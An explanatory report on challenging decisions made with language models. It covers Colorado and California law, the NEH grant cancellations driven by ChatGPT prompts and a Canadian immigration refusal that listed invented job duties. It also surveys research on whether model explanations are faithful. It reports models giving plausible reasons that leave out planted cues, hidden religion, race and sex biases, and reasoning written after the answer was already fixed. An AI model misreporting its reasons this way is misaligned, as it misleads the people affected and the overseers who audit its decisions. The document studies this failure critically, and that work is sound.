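| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders | The main reasons for a refusal, or how to request them, normally within 30 days of a complete application | None, though she can sue a lender that breaks the law |
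| California's rules | Businesses with revenue above roughly $28 million, data on 100,000 people or households, or most of their income from selling or sharing data | Before use, how the system works and how to opt out; on request, how it processed her data, its output and how the business used it | Either an opt-out beforehand or a human appeal afterwards, with exceptions |
| Colorado's act | Companies and nonprofits of any size, with exemptions for many insurers and health providers | Before use, that a system plays a part; within 30 days of a refusal, what that part was and how to request its name, version and developer and the kinds and sources of data used | Human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

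California's rules cover a system only if a business uses its output to decide without human involvement, so a model that only recommends will usually fall outside them. An employee counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Even when a system is covered, an employer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the system solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, provided the system works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The rules don't cover government benefits.

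Colorado's act covers a system that "materially influences" a decision, which includes recommending one. But it excludes tools that an individual uses "solely" to summarize, draft or present information for human review. This line may be hard to draw for tools like Nevada's appeal tool, because a draft ruling that refuses a claim is also a recommendation to refuse it. The act covers public benefits, but it defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", which fits a contractor running a benefits system more easily than the agency that hired it.

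The act gives a refused applicant less information than it gives the person reviewing the decision. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the main factors behind the model's output, must look at the available primary evidence, and must not simply default to the output. The applicant is entitled to an account of the model's role, but not expressly to those factors. She can correct false data but not "opinions, predictions, scores". If the model inferred from an ambiguous letter that she had resigned, the deployer might call that an opinion. Deployers must keep records for three years. These may include version numbers, but the act doesn't mention the prompt or the output.

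She also can't sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

As of early December 2026, the act does not yet apply. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI might delay it, but on November 20 Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1 as the deadline. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by then, which were still a draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses need more time. The attorney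 general has offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". If the office does, a company may face no consequences for a careless or perfunctory review.

### Should there be a general right to contest?

Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that the United States should give people a right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process but also applying to companies. American proposals had focused on audits and impact assessments, which examine a system as a whole. Kaminski and Urban want individuals to have this right as well.

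"The Right to Contest AI" classifies rights to contest decisions by whether the law lays down precise rules or general standards, and by whether it only prescribes a procedure or also determines who should win. Article 22 of the GDPR is a general standard about procedure. It lets people contest a decision but doesn't set out the steps or what would count as a good argument. The Fair Credit Billing Act, one of the paper's American examples, is much more precise. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, and the card company then has at most 90 days to resolve the dispute. It can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The law also defines what a billing error is. Card companies have handled disputes this way for decades, which is good evidence that companies can offer fair procedures to large numbers of people. But a wrong charge is easier to define than a wrong judgment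 about a job applicant, so a right to contest hiring decisions would probably have to rely more on general standards.

The main objection to an individual right is that it makes the person with the least time and information responsible for finding the mistakes, and leaves the system unchanged. Suppose a faulty prompt causes a model to wrongly refuse 1,000 people. If 50 of them appeal and 40 win, the other 960 are no better off. The deployer may cite the appeals as proof that its safeguards work. An audit of the prompt could have helped everyone, including people who never suspected a mistake.

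This is a good argument against relying on appeals alone, though Kaminski and Urban don't propose that. It applies more strongly to Colorado. The state's earlier act, which never took effect, would have required risk management from organizations using high-risk systems, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Its replacement focuses on notice, records and human review. Colorado has therefore given up much of the system-wide protection that an individual right was supposed to supplement, and it does not let people sue to enforce what remains.

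Audits have the opposite weakness, because a good overall record doesn't show whether one claimant was rightly refused. A single challenge can also expose a fault that nobody had looked for, as the teachers' lawsuit did in Houston. But one person's win helps the other 960 people only if somebody then searches for files with the same fault. None of these European or American laws expressly requires a deployer to make that search.

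## What happened when people challenged decisions made with a language model?

Two recent challenges are documented well enough to show why they worked. In one, American scholars went to court over research grants that federal officials had canceled with ChatGPT's help. In the other, a scientist in Canada asked the immigration department to reconsider a refusal that described someone else's job.

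### How ChatGPT came to sort humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for books, archives, documentaries and teaching. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million, ended within a few days. Judge Colleen McMahon reconstructed how this happened in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued on May 7, 2026.

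Two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, ran the review. Neither had worked in government or assessed research before. The agency's staff had already rated recent grants by how much they seemed to promote diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or other causes President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. The staff marked 1,162 grants "N/A", meaning they saw no connection. Fox asked ChatGPT about these grants.

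The American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026) reproduces Fox's prompt. He pasted in a description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." and then a brief explanation. He didn't define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. The descriptions were short summaries from a spreadsheet, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

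Because the question included the words "at all", almost any project about people could get a "Yes". The prompt also asked for the answer before the explanation, so ChatGPT wrote each explanation to fit an answer it had already given. It answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste rules. The explanation described the industry's influence on local officials and added "#DEI". ChatGPT also answered "Yes" for the restoration of the oldest Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York, saying the work would celebrate Dutch colonial culture.

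McMahon thought ChatGPT might have given the two men reasons to cancel grants because it inferred that they wanted them. That is plausible, but the loose wording of the question could by itself explain many of the answers. Giving ChatGPT the same descriptions with a definition of DEI and a more neutral question would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

Fox copied the explanations word for word into a list that also included the staff's ratings. The list marked 1,057 grants as DEI, and Cavanaugh testified that no grant related to DEI could be kept. DOGE also went through about 400 grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, and canceled most of them. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years remained. On these figures, a grant without the DEI label still had roughly a nine in ten chance of being canceled, so a scholar who got a mistaken "Yes" corrected would probably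 have lost the money anyway.

### A letter with nothing to answer

The scholars knew none of this. In its letter, DOGE told them that their grants no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and that the agency was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. The letter didn't mention DEI or ChatGPT or give a reason specific to the project. The version McMahon quotes invites "only urgent questions" and doesn't mention an appeal. DOGE had put the acting chairman's name at the bottom.

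The recipient of the plastics grant could have explained in a paragraph why the project had nothing to do with DEI, but had no way of knowing that anyone thought it did.

Three scholarly associations, a writers' association and several individual scholars sued in May 2025. The government first produced 27 documents as its record of the decision. They didn't show what criteria it had used, who had applied them, or that AI had played any part. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the government insisted that it didn't have to go beyond this record, and the plaintiffs alleged that it refused to search DOGE's files at all. In December 2025 the court ordered it to produce more. McMahon ordered it again in February 2026, saying she was "quite tired" of the disputes. The government eventually handed over about 3,700 more documents,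 which, together with the officials' testimony, revealed the prompt and ChatGPT's answers.

The grantees might have won something without that evidence. In July 2025, before any of it came out, McMahon found that they would probably succeed on their claim that the government had violated their freedom of speech. But they hadn't yet shown that they were likely to succeed on their claim that DOGE had acted without legal authority, and they added a claim of discrimination by race, sex and religion only after seeing the documents. The legal authority and discrimination claims both became grounds for the final ruling.

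They were also lucky that the evidence still existed. The acting chairman had set his Signal messages to delete themselves after a few days, and the plaintiffs asked for sanctions over the lost messages. McMahon refused because they hadn't shown that the loss hurt their case. ChatGPT's answers survived because Fox had kept each one in a spreadsheet. If he had noted only which grants to cancel, the court might never have seen the explanation about the Dutch house. Even this was not a full record of the decisions, since neither McMahon's account of the facts nor the plaintiffs' statement identifies the version of ChatGPT, and nobody could have rerun the decisions reliably. The plaintiffs didn't need to, because they were challenging how the government had used the answers.

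### "ChatGPT's doing"

The government argued that any classification of grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this argument and treated the classifications as the government's own, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and used the answers to decide which grants to end. She pointed out that lawyers who file AI-invented citations can't blame the software either.

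She also found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's explanations. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". But neither he nor the government could name a grant he had spared because he disagreed with a "Yes".

That isn't conclusive, because an official who shares the model's criterion may agree with it even after reading carefully. Fox testified that ChatGPT had been right to flag a documentary about Jewish women's slave labor during the Holocaust because it focused on Jewish culture and women's voices. He may well have believed that, but it is harder to believe that anyone read the explanation about the Dutch house and found it convincing.

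An agency that adopts a model's output therefore can't disown it, at least in McMahon's view. That would help the woman whose unemployment claim a model refused, but she would find it harder to prove an equal protection violation. Fox asked for a classification that the Constitution forbids, and then defended it under oath. The agency handling her claim would have asked only whether she met the conditions for benefits. Suppose the model refused women slightly more often than men with similar files. The agency would reply that it had never asked about sex, and a policy that is neutral on its face generally violates equal protection only if somebody intended to discriminate.

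She would also struggle to find the pattern. McMahon compared two projects about veterans. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences, and "No" for a program in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature. The comparison was good evidence alongside hundreds of explanations that mentioned race, religion or sex, though it wasn't a controlled test because the descriptions differed in more than ethnicity. The plaintiffs could make it because they had the whole spreadsheet, which someone with one letter about one file would lack.

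### What the court decided and what it left open

McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment because they punished people for the views their projects seemed to express and for an association with the previous administration. McMahon also ruled that the cancellations violated equal protection, because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to choose which grants to cancel, and that DOGE had no authority from Congress to cancel the agency's grants.

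The judge thought many of ChatGPT's classifications absurd, but ending a grant because of a "Yes" that was accurate by any definition of DEI was just as unlawful. The scholars therefore weren't contesting decisions in quite the sense that the woman with the refusal letter would be, because they didn't have to argue that each grant deserved to continue. They challenged the whole process, which made sense for more than 1,400 recipients of nearly identical letters. That approach would do little for someone when an agency applies a lawful rule but gets that person's facts wrong.

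McMahon also did not decide whether procedural due process entitled the scholars to better notice, to reasons or to a hearing. This is easy to confuse with her equal protection ruling, because the guarantee of equal protection against the federal government comes from the Fifth Amendment's due process clause. Nor did she decide the scholars' claim that the cancellations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how federal agencies must act. Recent emergency orders from the U.S. Supreme Court have made it doubtful that an ordinary federal trial court can hear such claims when grant money is involved. So the case leaves open whether a decision is unlawful simply because an agency took it from a model without checking that the explanation made sense, which is the question that matters for most people refused by a model.

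The ruling came 13 months after the letters. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers said in an Authors Guild statement that it reinstated more than $100 million in grants. One plaintiff, Elizabeth Kadetsky, had won $60,000 to write a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade. Her grant was due to run from May 2025 to the end of April 2026, and the judge ruled a week after that. The court had suspended the cancellations in the summer of 2025 and stopped the agency from giving the money to others, but according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it had not ordered the agency to pay.

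The scholarly associations have their own appeal before a federal appeals court. It concerns the closing of NEH offices and programs, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*. The trial court had dismissed the claims about those closings at an early stage.

### A scientist with an electrician's duties

Kémy Adé, who has a doctorate from the Sorbonne in the immunology of ageing, was a postdoctoral researcher and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario when she applied for permanent residence in Canada. The immigration department (IRCC) refused her in February 2026. Powell (2026), an immigration columnist for the *Jamaica Gleaner*, reports that the refusal letter gave a mismatch in her job duties as the reason. According to the Peoples Gazette (2026), retelling a *Toronto Star* report, the duties the department attributed to her included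 wiring and assembling control circuits and building control and robot panels.

Adé had never claimed to do any of this. In the letter, the department also disclosed that it had used generative AI in processing her application and that an officer had verified its output. Her lawyer asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file, which gave her a new decision but not necessarily a favorable one.

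The model may have invented the false duties, another applicant's papers may have got into the prompt, or an officer may have pasted in text from the wrong file. Adé didn't need to know which had happened, since the letter was wrong in any case. Other applicants might need to know, because if the department mixed up two files, an electrician may have received a letter about immunology.

The disclosure is hard to reconcile with the department's stated policy. In IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, a briefing note for parliamentary questions, the department states that it does not allow generative AI tools such as ChatGPT "in support of decision-making" on applications, and that none of its automated systems can refuse an application or recommend refusal. If that was still the policy in February, either somebody broke it or the department doesn't regard summarizing an applicant's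 work as supporting a decision. The second interpretation would be unconvincing, because once a summary describes an immunologist as someone who builds robot panels, refusal follows almost automatically, even if no software has recommended it. Colorado's exemption for tools that only summarize has the same weakness.

### The Chinook rulings

Canadian applicants had already gone to court over Chinook, an older piece of software that is not a language model. Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel. It puts information from the immigration department's case system into a spreadsheet so that officers can get through applications faster, and it offers standard wording for their notes.

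In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man argued that the department's refusal of his work permit was unfair and unreliable because of the Chinook software. Canada's Federal Court disagreed. It reasoned that an officer had made the decision, and that the court had to decide whether it was reasonable on the record, whether or not software had helped. The judge wrote that doing otherwise would "elevate process over substance". Later rulings have mostly taken a similar approach.

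This is close to McMahon's view that a tool's output belongs to the officials who adopt it, but in New York that view prevented the government from blaming the software, while in Canada it prevented an applicant from doing so.

The Canadian approach would probably have been enough for Adé. A court can set aside a decision as unreasonable if it rests on a serious mistake about the central evidence, and she could have made that argument without mentioning AI. The approach works less well when the mistake is harder to see. Chinook mostly rearranges information already in the system, so the judges did not have to consider software that writes new facts or gives reasons that fit the file but had nothing to do with the outcome. The approach also depends on what is in the record, because that is all the court looks at. The department has said it doesn't keep the Chinook spreadsheets that officers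 work from, and if it treated a model's drafts the same way, a judge would see only the finished letter.

### Without the documents or the mistake

If nobody had sued over the NEH grants, grantees would not have learned much by asking the agency. The acting chairman found some of ChatGPT's explanations unconvincing and asked DOGE to spare projects that plainly had nothing to do with DEI, but DOGE overruled him. He didn't know that ChatGPT had written the explanations, so he couldn't have told a grantee. A Freedom of Information Act request might have failed too, because the government maintains in other litigation that the act doesn't apply to DOGE.

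The evidence came out because organizations with lawyers spent months forcing the government to produce it. One of them represents more than 14,000 writers. Someone owed a few weeks of unemployment benefit can't usually find that kind of support, and may not have months to wait.

Adé needed far less help, because her letter contained a mistake that anyone could see. If the model had instead written that her work was mainly teaching, when it was mainly research, the mistake would have read like an officer's judgment, and she would have been left arguing about emphasis. She would have known from the disclosure that the department had used AI, but not which sentences came from it.

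If the letter had described the robot panels without mentioning AI, she could still have shown that the department was wrong by sending a letter from her university. The mistake seems to have mattered more than the disclosure, which mainly suggested how the mistake might have happened and probably helped to make it news. A disclosure would be more useful if it included the text the model had produced, since an applicant could then compare each statement with her own papers.

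Neither case shows how often challenges succeed. Both became known because something went visibly wrong or because a court forced disclosure. People who receive a believable letter that gives a false reason may never find out that it is false. Even an applicant who can check every fact about her own job can't tell from the letter whether the stated reason led to the refusal.

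## Are the reasons a model gives the reasons it decided as it did?

Suppose the refusal letter states that the woman claiming unemployment benefit left her job voluntarily. If that is false, she can send proof. But the model may have refused her because of a caseworker's doubtful note in the file, and cited her leaving because refusal letters usually discuss that. She could then disprove the stated reason, and the same model might refuse her again and give a different one.

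An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the decision, and merely plausible if it sounds like a good reason but does not. A decision letter can get the facts and the law right without being faithful.

### Why a fluent reason may not be the cause

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out four requirements for a faithful explanation. Each stated step must matter, so that replacing "she resigned" with "she did not resign" could change the outcome. The conclusion must depend on the stated steps and not on some unstated motive. The explanation must disclose every critical cause. The reasoning must also be sound by the standards that apply, such as logic or the law. They are less strict about soundness, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately. Such a report could help the woman get the refusal reversed by showing her where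 the reasoning went wrong.

Training and the prompt both favor explanations that fit the model's decision, and nothing checks those explanations against the computation that led to it. Many components inside the model work on the file at once, and Barez and colleagues argue that a single line of written reasoning can describe at most one of several routes to the answer. They recount an experiment on a model that had explained why the square root of 144 is 12. When the experimenters deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answered 12.

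In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri consider a benefits agency that scores claims by how closely their wording resembles that of past successful ones. Nobody can turn such a score into a readable reason, so the agency might ask a language model to write one. They argue that the model's explanation would imitate those officials wrote in similar past cases without identifying the ground for this decision, and that agencies shouldn't use it as a justification. Under the *Chenery* rule, courts similarly reject reasons that lawyers supply for a federal agency's decision after it was made.

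### Before the answer or after it

If a model writes its decision before its explanation, as ChatGPT did with the humanities grants, the explanation can't have contributed to the decision. A claimant has no reason to assume the explanation is accurate, though it can be, because the model processes the file again as it writes and may respond to the same facts.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is more likely to show why it decided as it did than an explanation written afterward, because the earlier reasoning can influence the decision. But it may still leave out something that influenced the decision more.

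A deployer may therefore have two texts about the same case: the reasoning written before the decision and the letter written after it. The affected person usually sees only the letter.

### Planting a cue

Nobody can read a model's true reasons off its parameters and compare them with the letter. Researchers have had to create situations in which they already know part of the cause. The usual test has four steps:

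1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a cue added that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer the cue suggests.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the cue.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023, on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. As Barez and colleagues describe it, they arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. The models often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The explanations contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers but no mention of the pattern.

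In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found the same problem in two newer models. Unlike the earlier ones, these were trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in about 25 percent of the cases where it had followed it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39 percent.

The results of the largest recent test are more mixed. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put 498 questions to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The test used six kinds of cue and took 41,832 runs, and in 10,276 of them the model switched to the suggested answer. The reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models and depended little on model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a possible update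 to the model and a looser definition of "acknowledge" explain the difference.

The models acknowledged some kinds of cue much more often than others. They acknowledged a claim that the answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key 79.4 percent of the time, a Stanford professor's opinion 53.9 percent of the time, and a statement that they had chosen this answer before 35.5 percent of the time. A benefits file is more likely to contain cues like the last two, such as a caseworker's opinion or an earlier refusal. Young didn't test such files, but if the pattern carries over, models would more often leave out the influences a claimant most needs to know about.

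Young also searched for keywords in the reasoning and in the final answer separately. About 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the cue, but only about 28.6 percent of the answers did. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mentioned it in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young interprets this as suppression, which may be too strong, because a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. But the gap still puts someone who receives only the final text at a disadvantage.

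### Influences that nobody planted

These cues are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models also give unfaithful reasoning, at a fairly low rate, in response to ordinary questions with no planted cue. More recent work has looked for unfaithful reasoning in decisions about people.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven models screen job, loan and university applications. Another model suggested characteristics that might affect the decisions and wrote pairs of applications that differed in only one of them. A characteristic counted as a hidden influence if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions and was cited in the reasoning for no more than 30 percent of the pairs with different outcomes.

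Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning, it called the debt an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan, but said creditworthiness outweighed the same debt when it approved the loan. It didn't give religion as a reason in either case. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved people with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the pairs in which the decision changed.

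The hidden effects of sex and race that Arcuschin and colleagues found all favored women and minority applicants. Two of the models also had higher loan approval rates, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points, when the application was in formal language. Someone who writes an appeal without a lawyer's help might reasonably worry that informal language would hurt their chances.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found larger effects in hiring. Telling models not to discriminate worked when the prompt was simple. But when they added a real company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favor of Black and female candidates. They also read Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on the 63 résumés where its decision changed with the candidate's apparent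 race or sex, and found that none of it acknowledged either.

These are strong findings about the models, but a single pair of letters is weaker evidence than it looks, because Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version of an application only once. If a model refuses the woman's loan application in 70 runs out of 100, two runs of the same application will give different answers 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so her two outcomes might have differed by chance. The evidence that religion mattered comes from the 2,500 applications together.

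### Cutting the reasoning short

Another way to test written reasoning is to interfere with it. In one version, the experimenter replaces all of the reasoning with three dots and asks the model for its answer. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning apparently wasn't needed.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a more gradual test on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They stopped each model at various points in its reasoning and made it answer immediately. They also trained a probe, a small program that predicts the final answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. Finally, they gave another model the reasoning up to that point and asked whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

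On general-knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers usually matched the final answer from near the start, long before the reader could tell which answer was coming. The model kept writing as though it were still deciding. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together, so the written steps seemed to help the model reach its answer. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe and the reader improved as the text got longer, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the harder questions it wrote some of its reasoning after it had settled on an answer.

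It isn't clear whether a model needs written reasoning to decide a benefits claim. It may need written steps to add up a year of irregular earnings, but it may decide whether an employer's letter describes a resignation as soon as it has read the letter. Karvonen and Marks suspect that screening résumés is an easy task for a model, because it can justify either outcome without much work. If they are right, written reasoning may be least informative about matters of judgment, which are also the hardest for an applicant to disprove.

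These tests have weaknesses. Barez and colleagues note that a model may change its answer only because the edited text is unlike anything it would write. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the removed reason wasn't genuine, either. If an official refused a claimant because she filed late and earned too much, he would still refuse her with one reason crossed out, even though both were genuine.

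### Asking what would have changed the decision

She could also ask the model what would have made it decide differently. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested how well seven models answer that question. In one task, the models predicted from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000. There were only 1,920 combinations, so the experimenters could run every one and find exactly where each model's prediction changed. They then asked each model to change a person's details so that its prediction would flip, and tested the altered version in a new conversation.

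On the income task, the models' suggestions worked 97 percent of the time on average, but they usually changed far more than necessary. In a similar task, OpenAI's o3 was asked what would make a house worth over $1.5 million, and it chose the largest house the data allowed in 46 percent of cases. When the models were asked for the smallest change that would work, their success rate on the income task fell to 36 percent, mostly because the changes they suggested were too small.

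A claimant would have the same trouble. If a model told her "You would have qualified with ten years of full-time work," that would probably be true, but she would learn almost nothing about why she was refused. "You would have qualified with two more weeks" would show her what decided her case, but the models were usually wrong about small changes like that. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91 percent of its failed suggestions failed every time, so inconsistency doesn't explain the errors.

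Newer models may do better, although the seven models tested showed no clear link between general ability and success at this task. Either way, an agency could run altered cases to find out where the predictions change, as the experimenters did, instead of relying on what the model predicts about itself.

### The case for reading the reasons anyway

None of this shows that a model's reasons are worthless. The same lead author, with different colleagues, has since made the best case that they contain real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. An observer (in practice, another language model) sees one case and the model's answer, and predicts its answer to a slightly different case. The observer does this once without the explanation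 and once with it. If A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, the score is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If an observer is right 70 percent of the time without it and 79 percent with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly about health, income and jobs, the scores ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from a different model that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This small advantage suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks. If its explanations were only generic text written to fit the outcome, another capable model's explanations should have helped just as much.

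In the same experiments, roughly 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. For the more capable models, the figure was about 7 percent. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, and its explanation was a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women changed places.

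Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, defend written reasoning by criticizing the planted-cue test. They argue that any readable explanation has to leave things out, so one that doesn't mention a cue may be incomplete without being false. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the reasoning that failed the cue test passed a different test of faithfulness. When they had the models answer repeatedly, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, had close to a 90 percent chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below 50 percent, and extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when the cue was a hidden label or a pattern of black squares.

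They also argue that a cue can affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions the cue. This fits the view that on hard tasks the text is part of the computation, because the model can't reach the answer without writing the steps. Barez and colleagues accept that this happens, and that people can use such text to catch a model misbehaving.

A claimant needs an explanation that shows her what to challenge, whereas the argument so far has mostly been about whether researchers can trust the text. A model might need every line of a long calculation to work out her entitlement and still start from the wrong date because a caseworker's note suggested it. The explanation could report that calculation accurately but omit the note, which was the source of the error. An incomplete explanation can therefore harm her as much as a false one. She also receives only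 one letter, so a hint that the model mentions in one of 16 attempts will probably not be in it.

People misreport their motives too, but Barez and colleagues reply that important human decisions usually come with other evidence to check the stated reasons against. For now, a model's reasons seem useful as a guide to how it tends to decide and as a lead to follow up in a particular case, but they aren't reliable enough to rule out a cause they don't mention.

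### Looking inside the model

If interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, worked well enough, nobody would have to rely on the model's own account of its reasons. One method, circuit tracing, tries to follow the steps that lead from a particular prompt to a particular output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replace parts of the model with more interpretable components trained to imitate them, then trace the steps through this substitute. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models.

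The best-known example is the sum 36 + 59. According to Barez and colleagues, the trace showed that the model used something like a lookup table, with a component for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60", while other components did more exact arithmetic. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the usual school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, which left out part of what it did.

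A second example is closer to a disputed decision. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to the hinted answer. If a similar trace for the woman's file showed that the model had started from a caseworker's recommendation and read the facts to fit it, that would be excellent evidence that its stated reasons were not its actual ones.

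Nobody can yet trace on demand the computation that led a model to its decision. Existing traces describe a substitute that only approximates the real model, and they cover problems that are short compared with a benefits file. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

Testing for one suspected influence is easier. Karvonen and Marks looked for race and sex inside four open-weight models. They ran texts about, for example, Black and white people through a model and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages gave them a direction, which is roughly a scale along which the model represents race. While the model was screening résumés, they moved its activations to the midpoint of that scale. Hiring gaps that had reached 11 percentage points fell below 2.5 points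 in every setting, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. Scores on a general-knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

Neutralizing the model's representation of race is useful as evidence as well as a remedy. If it makes the gap disappear, the gap very probably depended on race, whatever the written reasoning contained. But Karvonen and Marks examined the reasoning of commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and made their internal edits in the open-weight models, so they didn't show both results in the same model.

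In work published in 2026, Boppana and colleagues trained probes that could predict the answers of a model with 671 billion parameters from partway through its reasoning, which simpler probes could not do. Another approach is to build models that are easier to inspect. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which models trained with far fewer active connections had compact circuits that were easier to identify. Such models perform worse for their size and would have to be impractically large to be as capable as ordinary ones.

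### Could any of this be evidence in one person's case?

Most of these findings are rates across many cases, so they don't establish whether the model refused the woman for the reasons it gave. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) similarly argues that the research as a whole mostly leaves open how to judge an individual explanation.

The loan study shows how much a proven pattern can help her. Suppose a model refuses 50 percent of applicants who mention a majority religion, but would refuse only 46.3 percent of them if they mentioned a minority religion instead. If that change never turns an approval into a refusal, about 7 in every 100 refused applicants would otherwise have been approved (3.7 / 50). That is a serious fault in the system. But each refused applicant has only about a 7 percent chance of having lost the loan because of religion, and civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely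 true than not. The pattern would be stronger grounds for reopening her file, which Huang and Grote treat as a lower bar than overturning the decision.

She also couldn't easily establish the pattern herself. Arcuschin and colleagues used between 766 and 2,500 applications to test each characteristic, with at least two runs for each. A regulator or a large advocacy group could do that if the deployer gave them access to the system. Internal methods also require the model's parameters. Nevada's appeals tool runs on Google's technology, so the state may not have them, let alone the claimant. Barez and colleagues warn that the more detailed methods scale poorly to the largest models and that even experts find the results hard to interpret.

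Even if an agency showed that neutralizing race made no difference to its refusals, the model might still penalize informal writing. Arcuschin and colleagues can detect only the influences that their software identifies as candidates for testing.

Different methods of judging faithfulness can also give different results. In Young's study, two automated methods applied to the same 10,276 responses gave overall faithfulness rates of 69.7 and 82.6 percent, so they gave different verdicts on at least 1,324 responses. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the rates were 68.3 and 98.9 percent. An expert for the claimant and an expert for the agency could therefore apply published methods to the same text and reach opposite conclusions about whether it was faithful.

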